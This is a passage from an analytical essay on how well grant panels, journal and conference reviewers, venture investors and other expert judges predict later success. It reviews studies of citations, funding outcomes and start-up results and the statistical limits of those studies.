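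A smaller study reached a different result. Wang reports that Danthi and colleagues compared 165 NHLBI grants funded by the stimulus with 458 that had met the institute's usual funding cutoff. The stimulus grants were shorter and had smaller budgets, but the two groups' citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. If citation impact per dollar varied as much as citations do in the full NIH data, Danthi and colleagues' comparison of 165 grants with 458 would reliably detect only a gap of about 50% or more, several times larger than the one Park and colleagues found. The per-dollar measure may also have favoured the smaller grants. Danthi and colleagues showed that grants below the line can be good value, but they had too few such grants to show that the ranking was uninformative.

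Neither study compared projects just above the funding line with those just below it. Park and colleagues didn't have the scores, and their ordinary group includes the applications that panels liked best, for which scores are most informative. Their results suggest that panels can separate a strong batch of applications from a somewhat weaker one. An agency that moved its funding line from the 12th percentile to the 14th would probably see no difference in the additional grants.

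### Evidence from other countries

Researchers studying New Zealand's Marsden Fund, which pays for basic research in all fields, had panel evaluations and later results for both funded and rejected proposals, which the NIH studies lacked. In *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015) used these data to separate the effect of the money from the panels' ability to predict results.

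Gush and colleagues followed the teams behind 1,263 proposals from 2003 to 2008, all of which had reached the fund's second round. In the version of the study published in 2018, they estimated that a grant raised a team's publications by 6% to 15% and its citation-weighted papers by 11% to 22%. But they found no systematic evidence that teams with better-rated proposals were more successful afterwards.

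This is probably the strongest evidence against panels' ability to rank good proposals, since it doesn't depend on winners alone. Its weaknesses are that the first round had already removed the proposals the panels rated lowest, which narrows the range again, and that the fund is very selective. It made 101 awards from 1,222 applications in 2014, according to *The effect of public funding on research output*, a summary by Motu, the institute that carried out the study.

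The study's other weakness is that it counted everything the researchers published, including work unrelated to the proposal. When Li and Agha counted papers this way, citations fell by 1.0% for each percentile point instead of 1.6%. With an association that weak, a study of 1,263 proposals might have only an even chance of detecting it. Researchers could also apply in more than one round. Motu's *Evaluation of Marsden Fund shows Scientific Output Increased* reports that the average team member submitted six proposals between 2000 and 2012 and received 1.2 grants, so many who lost one round won another.

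Dutch evidence on younger researchers is similar. *Early career grants, performance, and careers* (Van den Besselaar and Sandström, 2015) examined 260 applicants for early-career grants in three social science fields about ten years after they applied. The winners had somewhat better publication records than the unsuccessful applicants as a whole, and the decisions had low to moderate predictive validity. But the winners had no advantage over the best-performing unsuccessful applicants. This second comparison is a severe test because it sets all the winners against only the strongest of the others, though it does show that the panels passed over many people who were just as productive. The winners still had better careers, perhaps partly because of the grants themselves.

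In a 2018 systematic review of 105 studies, cited by Wang, Guthrie and colleagues concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor of later performance. "Weak" fairly describes a correlation of 0.09 among funded grants, or about 0.2 across all applications. But by the earlier arithmetic, a correlation of 0.2 means that the top-scored tenth would receive about 1.5 times as many citations as a random tenth.

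More recent evidence comes from papers rather than grants, because conferences publish the scores of work they rejected. In 2026, Wang took 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected, ranked them by average review score, and checked how often other researchers later cited them. The top-ranked papers were cited more than a random sample of the same rejected papers, whether Wang selected a small share of them or a larger one.

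## What happens to papers that reviewers rejected

Researchers usually send a rejected manuscript elsewhere. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that 71.7% of the manuscripts one radiation oncology journal had rejected from a 2010–2012 sample had appeared in other journals by July 2014. This makes it possible to compare the later citations of accepted and rejected papers. The same comparison is rarely possible with grants, because projects that funders turn down often never happen.

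Journal reviewers also have an easier task than grant panels, because the research they judge is already done. If journal reviewers forecast badly, grant panels are unlikely to do better, but good forecasts from journal reviewers wouldn't show that panels can judge plans equally well.

### The fourteen most-cited papers

In the best-known study, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared elsewhere, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*. The journals had rejected all 14 of the papers that were later cited most, including 12 that editors turned down without sending them to reviewers (desk rejection).

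The rejection of all the top 14 papers is weaker evidence against the journals than it sounds, because they accepted only 62 of the 819 papers that eventually appeared in print. If they had picked 62 at random, they would have missed all of the top 14 about one time in three. They did accept the 15th, as Clancy notes, and a random draw would also catch about one of the top 15 on average. The 12 desk rejections are not surprising either, since editors desk-rejected roughly three quarters of all the papers the journals turned down, or about 11 in every 14.

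So the figure is modest evidence that these journals couldn't recognise the very best papers, but it doesn't show that they were hostile to important work. If their decisions had correlated with citations at 0.2, they would have had a more than 90% chance of accepting at least one of the 14, and any paper they accepted had the advantage of a famous journal's readership. They did better with ordinary papers. On average, accepted papers drew more citations than rejected ones, and papers rejected after review drew more than desk-rejected ones.

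### Comparing papers that got the same verdict

Acceptance by a leading journal can raise a paper's citations, much as a grant can raise a researcher's output. Teplitskiy and Bakanic (2016) avoid this problem by looking only at accepted papers, but that leaves a narrower range of papers to compare (range restriction). Some studies also look at rejected papers alone.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, looked up the conference's 1,678 submissions seven years later and reported the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, about a quarter of them only as preprints. Among these 680, the correlation between the average review score and the logarithm of citations was 0.22. Among the 414 accepted papers, it was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation looked strong when they pooled the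 two groups, but they discounted it because acceptance had probably added citations.

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the conference was good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. Range restriction explains part of the contrast. If scores were equally informative throughout, a correlation of 0.22 among the lower three quarters of papers would imply about 0.30 across the whole pool and 0.15 among the top quarter. The observed correlation in the top quarter was 0.05, a little under two standard errors below 0.15, so the data support their conclusion but don't settle it. The 584 rejected papers they couldn't find add uncertainty. If most of those had low scores and few readers, the true correlation among rejected papers is higher than 0.22.

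Even a validity of 0.30 is far below 0.74, the maximum possible given how much that year's two committees agreed. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. A second committee would replace about half of the accepted papers, as *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) confirmed for the 2021 conference, so some misses of this kind are inevitable.

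The largest study, Card and DellaVigna's *What do Editors Maximize?* (2017), covered 29,868 submissions to four leading economics journals and found a clearer link between reviewers' recommendations and later citations. Economists often post drafts online, so Google Scholar records citations even to papers that no journal has published. Papers with two "reject" recommendations typically had about 6 citations, compared with about 12 for papers with one "reject" and one strong recommendation to revise and resubmit, and about 30 for papers with two strong recommendations. Among papers that editors invited for revision, those with the strongest support drew about 65% more citations than borderline ones. Clancy reports that in the study's 2020 version, rejected papers with better recommendations also drew more citations.

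Teplitskiy and Bakanic found no such link in sociology. For 167 articles in the *American Sociological Review*, most published between 1978 and 1981, the correlation between reviewers' scores and 32 years of citations was −0.05. A sample that small can't rule out a true correlation of 0.1. The scores also came from the last round of review. Reviewers seldom lower a score after a revision, so these scores varied even less than first-round scores would have.

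| Study | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Siler, Lee and Bero (medicine) | Positive, but too weak to distinguish from chance (40 papers) | Weakly positive (89 papers) |
| Cortes and Lawrence (machine learning) | Correlation 0.05 (414 papers) | Correlation 0.22 (680 papers) |
| Teplitskiy and Bakanic (sociology) | Correlation −0.05 (167 papers) | Not studied |
| Card and DellaVigna (economics) | Positive, among papers invited for revision | Positive |

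A test on the medical sample of 40 accepted papers would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about three times in four, so its result is weak evidence for or against a correlation.

### How much acceptance adds

Card and DellaVigna also tested how much publication inflates editors' apparent foresight. Among papers with similar referee recommendations and similar authors, those that editors invited for revision received about twice as many citations as those they rejected. The editors may have noticed something not reflected in the recommendations, or publication may have attracted readers. Card and DellaVigna therefore looked at papers submitted in 2012 and 2013, few of which had appeared in any journal when they counted citations in 2015. The advantage among these papers was only about 35%, from which Card and DellaVigna infer that publication accounts for roughly half of the editors' apparent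 insight. The true share may be smaller, because young papers have few citations, which leaves less room for a gap.

Another of their comparisons avoids the problem because it includes only papers the journal rejected. Those rejected after going to referees had about 80% more citations than those that were desk-rejected. Editors therefore seem to learn something from a first reading, though the referees' reports may also have improved the papers or helped them get into better journals.

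*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, a study of ecology, found that rejected papers gained only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually took them. But Teplitskiy and Bakanic cite a survey covering 80,748 biomedical articles in which previously rejected articles drew more citations than those the first journal had accepted. Only 37% of authors replied to that survey. Extra rounds of revision may also have improved the rejected articles, in which case their later success doesn't show that the first journal misjudged them.

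### What reviewers were looking for

Reviews may correlate weakly with citations because reviewers weren't trying to forecast impact. Teplitskiy and Bakanic examined the text of the sociology reviews and found that reviewers concentrated on whether the argument was sound. None of them discussed a paper's citation prospects, according to Clancy, and only about 6% of negative comments concerned the choice of topic.

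In 2014, NeurIPS asked reviewers to score each paper's quality and to say whether it might have a major impact or was unlikely to have much. Among accepted papers, the impact answers correlated with citations at 0.16, which is weak but stronger than the correlation for quality scores. This mildly supports the NIH's practice of scoring importance separately from rigor. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly with citations, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which other researchers find easier to use and cite.

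Reviewers in economics also seem to give too little weight to authors' records, at least for predicting citations. At the same level of referee support, papers by authors with eight or more recent publications in good journals drew two to three times as many citations as papers by authors with none. To check whether readers simply cite famous authors too much, Card and DellaVigna showed economists pairs of published papers and asked how many citations each deserved relative to the other. The answers implied that prolific authors deserved only 2% fewer citations, in relative terms, than they had received, so Card and DellaVigna conclude that referees hold such authors to a higher standard. However, the economists had seen the real citation counts before answering, which may have anchored their judgment.

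*Science* and *Science Advances* accepted 11.6% of submissions from corresponding authors at the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% from those at the least prestigious, according to the University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends*. Without data on later citations, these rates don't show whether editors favoured authors at prestigious institutions or received better papers from them.

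Authors know things about their papers that reviewers miss. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that authors' rankings of their own submissions to ICML 2023, a machine learning conference, predicted citations better than review scores did, for both accepted and rejected papers. The difference persisted among papers with similar review scores. ICML had rejected 7 of the 22 submissions that later passed 150 citations. It had accepted the other 15, about twice as many as it would have by accepting a random third of submissions. Authors may promote their favourite papers harder, which would make their rankings partly self-fulfilling. They might also rank less honestly if acceptance depended on the rankings.

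### Newer papers at ICLR

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) ranked 126 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 by human reviewers' scores. The ten highest-scored papers included 5 of the 13 most cited. Ten papers chosen at random would include at least that many only about once in a thousand tries. Acceptance may have helped some of those papers gain citations, and the sample leaves out most work that its authors never published or posted.

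The same study shows that incomplete citation records can hide a real link between reviewers' judgments and later citations. In an earlier collection of citation data, 57% of the papers had no citations after a year, compared with 8% in a fuller collection with the same cutoff. A reviewer who had correctly picked out a popular paper would often have looked wrong in the earlier data.

The results differ for other measures of success. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) examined disruptiveness, which is roughly how much a paper redirects later work rather than extending earlier work. Accepted and rejected ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 had almost the same average disruptiveness, and 10.3% of the rejected papers were in the most disruptive tenth, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones. The comparison included more than 22,000 papers, so a small sample can't explain the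 lack of a gap, but a poor measure of disruptiveness could.

*ReviewGuard* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between human ratings and later citations among the 1,000 most-cited papers that reviewers had rejected and another venue later published. This is much higher than the NeurIPS figure, but the two are hard to compare because these papers were chosen by their eventual citations. *ReviewGuard* also notes that a rejected paper's later success doesn't prove the rejection was a mistake.

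Counts of rejected papers can miss those that authors withdraw after seeing their first scores. For the 2025 conference, authors withdrew a quarter of the reviewed papers, including 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. A study that leaves out these papers excludes many whose low scores were probably right, so it likely understates how well reviewers screen.

### Publishing first and reviewing later

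Heesen and Bright (2021) argue in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* that journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. Scientists would post a paper in a public archive when they thought it was ready, and update it as comments came in. Journals would then review these public papers and collect the ones they liked. The proposal doesn't cover grants, where a funder has to choose before spending the money.

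Heesen and Bright judge the change only by how efficiently science produces knowledge. Reviewing takes time that scientists could spend on research, and it delays results that others could build on. Clancy reports that even the most highly cited rejects in the medical study took up to 500 days from submission to publication elsewhere. Heesen and Bright find that each possible effect they consider either favours the change, makes little difference or has too little evidence to judge. Since they find nothing that favours the present system, they say nobody needs to decide how much each effect matters. They also point out that parts of mathematics and physics already work largely this way.

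Heesen and Bright's argument is weakest where it counts two effects of peer review as neutral because nobody has measured them well. One is the assurance that review gives to outsiders who rely on published work, and the other is the chance it gives unknown scientists to find readers. These effects may still be large. A false medical result that changes how doctors treat patients could do more harm than many months of delay. If every paper were published immediately, readers might choose what to read by the author's name, whereas a journal that hides names gives a newcomer's paper some chance on its merits. Heesen and Bright concede that their conclusion is uncertain and ask for more research on these points.

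The citation studies found that reviewers' judgments contain some information about which papers other researchers will use, which gives people who defend peer review another reason to keep reviewers. Heesen and Bright would keep them too, but have them judge papers after publication. Economists already read and cite one another's drafts while referees are still considering them, and referees' recommendations in economics predict citations relatively well.

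## How well venture investors pick start-ups

Venture investors have more to gain from choosing well than grant reviewers or journal referees do. They usually take a share of the profits, and their results are eventually measured in money rather than citations. They also invest in stages, so they can learn from a small investment before making a larger one.

Measuring results in money has drawbacks too. A start-up can take ten years to be sold or listed on a stock exchange, so many studies use earlier signs of success, such as how much money a company has raised. Investors also advise companies and help them recruit, so an investor's good record can reflect this help as well as skill in choosing companies.

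### One firm's scores and returns

In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) report that about 55% of the US start-ups that first received early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009 lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but these produced about half of all gross returns.

Kerr and colleagues tested whether investors could predict which companies would do well, using the records of a successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. The firm's partners had scored each company when they first invested, and the correlation between their average score and the eventual return was 0.1. Companies that returned more than three times the investment had received about the same initial scores as those that failed. Among angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies,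 the correlation between initial interest and success was below 0.1.

These figures cover only companies that the investors chose to fund, so range restriction weakens them as it does with grants. They show that the partners could barely rank their own picks. Most studies can't test whether those picks were better than the companies the firm turned down, because venture firms seldom share records of the deals they reject.

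### Following more than 8,000 deals

Jang and Kaplan had such records from a Chicago firm that makes small investments in very young companies, mostly in the American Midwest. Between August 2015 and December 2021 the firm considered 8,815 deals, studied and scored 366 of the companies in depth, and invested in 114. Jang and Kaplan then used PitchBook, a commercial database, to find out how much venture money each company had raised by March 2024.

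The next table leaves out companies that the firm rejected for being outside the Midwest, since it might have liked some of them.

| Outcome by March 2024 | Not scored | Scored but not funded | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised at least $1 million | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| Raised at least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Raised at least $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Raised at least $50 million | 1% | 2% | 4% |
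| Failed | 56% | 32% | 26% |

Results improved with each step of scrutiny. The middle column is good evidence of selection, because the firm picked out those companies as better than average but gave them no money. However, a British study cited by Jang and Kaplan suggests that close questioning by an investor may itself help a start-up. About 8% of all the Midwestern companies in the table raised at least $10 million, so the firm's 32% was four times that rate.

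The firm still backed only about one in twelve of the companies that reached $10 million, and two thirds of the companies it backed never reached that amount.

If scores and outcomes follow bell curves, these results imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the firm's judgment and later success. That is about twice the rough estimate for NIH panels across all applications, but the comparison favors the investors because their pool probably contained many companies plainly unsuitable for venture money. A correlation of 0.4 across all candidates would shrink to about 0.15 within the top 2%, roughly the share that venture firms fund, which helps explain the result from Kerr and colleagues. An investor who chooses fairly well from the whole pool can therefore be nearly unable to rank the companies chosen.

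However, raising money is an imperfect measure of success, because it depends on what other investors like and the Chicago firm helps its companies find their next investors. Failure depends less directly on investors' tastes, and the difference in failure rates between the companies the firm funded and those it scored and rejected was small enough to be due to chance. Jang and Kaplan think selection explains more of the firm's record than help does, because the firm gave little operational advice and many of the rejected companies found other venture investors who could help them.

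The measure also missed the firm's best deal. By December 2022, half of the 26 funded companies that had raised at least $10 million were worth more than three times what the firm had paid, compared with 6 of the 63 that had raised less. But one of those 63, which had raised under $1 million, sold for almost 70 times the firm's investment. If the firm had invested equally in all 89 companies, that sale would account for about a quarter of their combined value.

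### The founders or the business

The Chicago firm scored companies on their team, market, product and "exit", which covered the prospects for further funding or a sale. The scores for team and product differed most between the companies it funded and those it rejected.

Team scores predicted whether a company would raise $1 million, but not whether it would raise $10 million or survive. Product scores predicted whether it would raise $10 million and $25 million, and higher product scores were associated with a lower risk of failure. Market scores predicted raising $50 million in some analyses, but this result is fragile because so few companies raised that much. Companies with high scores for both product and market were more likely to raise $10 million than the ones the firm backed. Requiring a high team score as well didn't improve the odds. Jang and Kaplan found this pattern in the same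 companies they tested it on, so an investor who used it to choose companies should expect a smaller gain.

Investors may give founders too much weight. A good team may help a company raise its first million partly because early investors look for good teams. If so, a high team score partly causes the funding it predicts. Later, a company can replace its managers more easily than its product. A study by Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg found that companies on their way to a stock market listing changed their managers more than their line of business.

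Investors can also be wrong to give too little weight to the team. Kerr and colleagues recount that Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures admired Airbnb's founders but turned the company down in 2009 because his firm couldn't imagine "air mattresses on the living room floors" as the next hotel room. By the time they wrote, Airbnb had 500,000 listings.

### Judging a venture from a short summary

A free mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asks experienced entrepreneurs and executives to judge ventures that are often little more than an idea. *Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) followed 652 ventures that joined the service between 2005 and 2012. Staff wrote a short, standardized summary of each venture, with little information about its founders, and sent it to all active mentors, more than 100 on average. Each mentor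 then decided whether to offer help.

The number of mentors interested in a venture could hardly have affected how it later fared, because the entrepreneurs never learned the number and the service initially gave each venture two to four mentors regardless of how many had volunteered. This makes the mentors' interest a clearer test of judgment than an investor's record. Investors give money and encouragement to the ventures they favour, which may help those ventures succeed.

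Of the ventures, 22.4% reached regular sales. Ventures with mentor interest one standard deviation higher were 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so. That is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.09, which is low for a measure that pools the opinions of about a hundred people. But the mentors saw only a summary, and they were saying whether they wanted to work on a venture rather than forecasting its sales.

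The experts' accuracy differed greatly between industries. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, the later published version of the study, covers 537 ventures and 251 experts. The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile services, or business software. In the earlier version, Scott and colleagues found that the link between experts' judgments and ventures' outcomes was particularly strong for ventures based on academic research or with a patent application or similar protection. An expert who reads about a new medical device can ask whether it works and whether hospitals need it, but a consumer app's success may depend on tastes that nobody has yet observed.

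Much of the mentors' predictive power came from those with little or no experience in the venture's industry. Mentors' interest predicted success only among those without doctorates. There were far fewer specialists, so their combined opinion was noisier, and Scott and colleagues don't conclude that expertise makes an individual a worse judge.

### A business-plan contest in Nigeria

Trained judges reading longer documents did worse in YouWiN!, a Nigerian government contest that drew 23,844 applications in 2011. Organisers cut the field to 6,000, offered those applicants four days of training, and received 4,517 full business plans, averaging 13,000 words. Twenty judges with business experience scored the plans on ten criteria, usually spending 30 to 45 minutes per plan. The best 2,400 became semi-finalists, of whom 480 won grants on their scores and 720 by random draw. The grants averaged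 almost $50,000.

McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* compared the judges' scores with results three years later for more than 1,050 winners and as many non-winners. McKenzie and Sansone analysed the two groups separately so that the grant's effect wouldn't distort the comparison. Among non-winners, higher scores went with slightly worse survival, employment, sales and profits, but none of these links was statistically significant. Among winners, higher scores predicted only employment, and that link weakened when they adjusted for grant size.

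With about 1,050 firms, a study would detect a correlation of 0.1 nine times out of ten, so chance probably doesn't explain the failure to find one. Range restriction can't fully explain it either. The first round had removed most applicants, but the remaining scores still ranged from 2 to 73 out of 100 among the non-winners. The firms' results also varied widely. Among winners still in business, a firm at the 90th percentile earned about 100 times the profit of one at the 10th.

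Some of the judges' individual scores did predict outcomes. Non-winners who scored higher for "ability to manage" did better on all four outcomes, mainly because they were more likely to have a business. Among winners, firms that scored one standard deviation higher for job creation had 1.1 more workers three years later. The judges' overall impression of each plan, which they scored separately, predicted nothing useful. This suggests that adding up ten criteria obscured the few that were informative. Some links would be expected by chance among ten scores and four outcomes, but the result for the management score held up after a statistical correction for this.

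A second team rescored 204 plans and gave nearly the same average score as the original judges, which reassured the organisers about the scoring. However, two sets of judges can give the same average score and still rank the plans quite differently.

Simple facts about the applicants predicted success somewhat better than the judges did. Non-winners had better results if they were men, were older (the contest had an age limit of 40) or did well on a test of abstract reasoning. But models using such facts accounted for no more than about 13% of the variation in sales or profits. Machine learning methods with access to 566 pieces of information were no more accurate overall. The best models found about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, compared with the 10% that would be found by choosing a tenth of the firms at random.

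### Inventions in Canada

The best forecasts of new products come from a Canadian programme that charges independent inventors for advice (about $185 in 1995). An analyst spends five to seven hours on each idea, compares it with similar ones in a library of past reviews, and rates it on 37 criteria, such as technical performance, likely demand and production cost. The analyst then grades the idea overall, from A (recommended for development) to E (strongly advised to stop), and discusses the grade with colleagues before they agree on a final rating.

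For *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, Åstebro and Koehler (2007) surveyed inventors to learn whether their products had ever earned sales revenue. They had complete data for 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993 and 465 from 1994 to 2001.

| Rating | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
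| B | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

The ratings from the first period have an AUC of 0.81, far higher than any found in studies of funded grants, but those from the second period have an AUC of only about 0.60. By then the analysts rated 82% of ideas D and almost none A or E, so their ratings no longer separated the extremes. The headline result therefore depends heavily on 28 ideas rated A in the early 1990s.

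Inventors also saw their ratings, and some of those told to stop presumably did, which could make the analysts look more accurate than they were. This is a less convincing explanation for the differences among inventions that reached the market, where the median return was +26% for those rated A or B, −13% for C and −28.5% for D.

Even in the good years, the analysts were better at ranking ideas than at estimating their chances of success. If ratings of A, B and C count as predictions of success, 103 of the 148 predicted successes failed. The ratings were advice, though, and a C meant only that an inventor could go ahead and expect modest returns. Åstebro and Koehler think the analysts concentrated on the details of each idea and neglected how rarely inventions succeed. The programme didn't collect success rates systematically, and its staff first saw such figures in 1997. Åstebro sees the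 same problem among people who evaluate start-ups for a living. Their forecasts tend to be overconfident, according to HEC Paris' *Entrepreneurs Need a Scientific Way to Decide*, whereas weather forecasters learn from regular feedback.

A low base rate of success can also make a method look better than it is. Astebro and Elhedhli report in *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics* that a simple count of an invention's good and bad points correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes in new cases. Predicting that every idea would fail would have been right for 89% of the 559 inventions, so the count is useful only because it identifies some of the successes.

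The Canadian analysts had an easier task than the Nigerian judges or the venture partners. The inventions they assessed had not been screened beforehand, and some had obvious technical flaws or no novelty. Success meant only making some sales, which is much easier than becoming one of the few companies that produce most of a fund's returns. The analysts also spent hours looking for outside evidence about each idea, whereas the Nigerian judges scored only what applicants had written.

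### Skill, luck and access to deals

Some venture firms stay successful for decades, which may seem odd if venture investors forecast so poorly. Earlier research found correlations of almost 0.7 between a venture fund's returns and those of the same firm's next fund. Mutual funds, which buy shares that anyone can buy, show almost no such persistence.

*The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) examined whether venture firms' early success predicted their later success, using US investments made between 1961 and 2008. Each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments was associated with a 1.6 percentage point increase in the share of its later investments that went public. Just under 20% of all investments went public, so this is a relative increase of about 8%. Roughly half of the increase disappeared when the paper compared investments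 made in the same year, state, industry and stage of development.

A new venture firm's early success depended heavily on when it invested and in which industries and states. Its investments usually did well if other firms' investments in the same industries, states and years did. Nanda and colleagues isolated the part of each firm's early success that they could predict from other firms' results. This part can't reflect the firm's own skill at choosing companies, but it predicted later success as strongly as the firm's full record did.

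Firms with early successes do not seem to be better at spotting promising industries. When they moved into industries or regions that were new to them, they chose no better than other firms. But they did get access to different deals, investing in larger groups with other firms and in later rounds, when a company's prospects were clearer. Allowing for this removed most of their remaining advantage. Founders prefer investors with good reputations and sometimes accept a lower price from them, so a lucky start can bring better companies to a firm with ordinary judgment. Firms' results drift back toward the average, but this can take a decade or more.

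Other studies have found that individual investors matter more. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) cites research by Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf in which the partner on a start-up's board mattered far more to its success than the partner's firm. Jackson and Strebulaev's own study follows more than 100,000 people who worked at US venture firms between 1996 and 2025. The investments of someone with five earlier successes were about 7 percentage points more likely to succeed, compared with an average success rate of about 15%. Jackson and Strebulaev interpret this as strong evidence of lasting personal skill, although they can't separate skill at choosing companies from skill at helping them.

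They also found that the top 5% of investors made about 90% of the industry's net profits. That is weak evidence of skill, because luck alone could produce very unequal results. If every investor held ten companies picked at random, with values as unequal as those of Y Combinator's start-ups, the most valuable 0.5% of companies would belong to at most 5% of the investors. Those investors would hold more than two thirds of the value despite choosing no better than the rest.

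The same study provides some of the best evidence that reputation matters. Jackson and Strebulaev compared people who just made *Forbes* magazine's annual Midas List of the 100 best venture investors with people who just missed it. Over the next few years, those who made the list each had about 0.13 more successful investments, an increase of about 10% relative to the average. The gain came from new investments, while the companies they already held did no better. Being listed can't improve an investor's judgment, so the most likely reason is that more good companies wanted their money. The researchers had to reconstruct the magazine's method to identify the near misses, and their reconstruction matched the real list only about 60% of the time.

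Some of venture investors' lasting success comes from their access to start-ups, and nobody has established how much of the rest comes from choosing well. An investor's record is therefore a poor guide to how well they would do on a grant panel, where a member's fame has little effect on which proposals it receives.

### What an algorithm can see

A machine learning model can also test whether investors ignored information that was available when they chose. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used French government data on 121,936 companies founded between 1998 and 2010. They trained an algorithm on the first three groups of founders to predict a company's performance from facts known at its creation, then tested it on the 2010 group.

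Investors and the algorithm largely agreed. The median venture-backed company was at the 83rd percentile of the algorithm's predictions for a successful sale or listing. But investors also backed companies with predictably poor prospects. Dropping the half of their companies that the algorithm ranked lowest would have raised the estimated return per euro invested by 40%.

Investors gave some traits of founders more weight than their link with success justified. Men were 1.4 times as likely to receive funding as the predictions supported, founders based in Paris twice as likely and graduates of elite schools three times as likely. Founders with these traits did succeed more often on average, but Lyonnet and Stern argue that investors exaggerated the difference because the most famous successful founders tend to have these traits.

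The evidence that investors passed over good companies is less certain than the evidence that they backed poor ones. The data don't show which founders wanted venture money, and a profitable family business may not have needed it. Lyonnet and Stern therefore repeated the comparison with companies in the same industries and places as those with venture backing, and the companies the algorithm picked still had an estimated return 50% higher. They had to estimate these returns because companies without investors have no investment returns to observe. Jang and Kaplan add that nobody knows which of the French companies the investors had considered.

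The Nigerian study found no such gain from machine learning, but its algorithms had only about 2,000 firms to learn from, all of which had already passed a first round. Simple formulas have outperformed venture investors before. In an experiment that Åstebro and Koehler describe, 51 experienced investors classified ventures correctly between 17% and 40% of the time, while a formula that weighted each piece of information equally was right 60% of the time.

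An investor who relied on such tools might still be worse off. Lyonnet and Stern cite Bonelli (2023), who found that venture firms using data-driven methods were better at avoiding start-ups that fail but less likely to pick the very largest successes, which matter most to a fund's returns.

### Small stakes and early exits

Venture investors make up for weak foresight by paying to learn more. Kerr and colleagues give an example. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000; otherwise it is worth nothing. Its expected value is $100, so nobody should fund it. Now suppose one project in ten would pass a test, and a project that passes has a 10% chance of success. The overall chance is still 1%, but the investor now pays the $110 only after a pass, when the project is worth $1,000 on average. The expected profit after a pass is $890. Since only one project in ten passes, the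 test is worth buying at any price below $89.

The value of the test depends on how much it reveals. If half of all projects passed and a pass raised the chance of success only to 2%, the test would be worth no more than $45. The test also helps only if the investor acts on a bad result. Venture firms often keep investing in a company's later rounds, partly to protect their share and partly because they become attached to the company, according to research cited by Nanda and colleagues.

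Venture investors use early investments to test start-ups. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* that it is virtually impossible to know a venture's potential without a sequence of investments. An investor starts with a small stake, puts more into companies that make progress, and tries to abandon the rest before spending much on them.

Holding many small stakes also reduces the risk of missing every big success. In the Chicago firm's portfolio, 4% of companies raised at least $50 million. At that rate, a portfolio of 30 investments would have about a 29% chance of including no such company, compared with about 1% for the firm's 114 investments. The firm's typical first investment was $35,000 from its first fund and $100,000 from its second.

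This approach works best where early tests are cheap. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* that when the cost of starting some kinds of company fell, investors began giving a little money and less supervision to more start-ups, which they were readier to abandon. Innovations that could be tested quickly and cheaply gained most. Complex technologies, for which a first experiment costs more and reveals less, received a smaller share of the total. In renewable energy, for example, a new way of making fuel may need a full-sized plant before anyone knows whether it is profitable. Kerr and colleagues report that venture firms largely withdrew from such projects after losing money on biofuels and solar power.

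The MIT mentors had some foresight about start-ups in energy, hardware and medicine, where testing an idea tends to be expensive. The study detected none in software and consumer services, where a company can often put a product in front of customers within months. Careful selection may therefore be most valuable in fields where testing ideas is most expensive for investors.

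## Whether review penalises novel and risky proposals

Many scientists think grant panels are timid because they usually commit several years of money on the strength of a written plan, whereas a venture investor can back an odd idea with a small first payment. Wang reports that Guthrie and colleagues, in a 2018 review, called a bias against innovative work the clearest documented effect of grant review. Newer evidence is more mixed, and much of the conflict comes from researchers treating novelty and risk as the same thing.

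### Random and systematic error

Much of the disagreement among reviewers works like random error, so averaging more scores reduces it. Averaging would not remove a systematic error, such as a shared bias against unusual work. If every reviewer scores a novel proposal slightly too low, the average will also be too low, however many reviewers there are.

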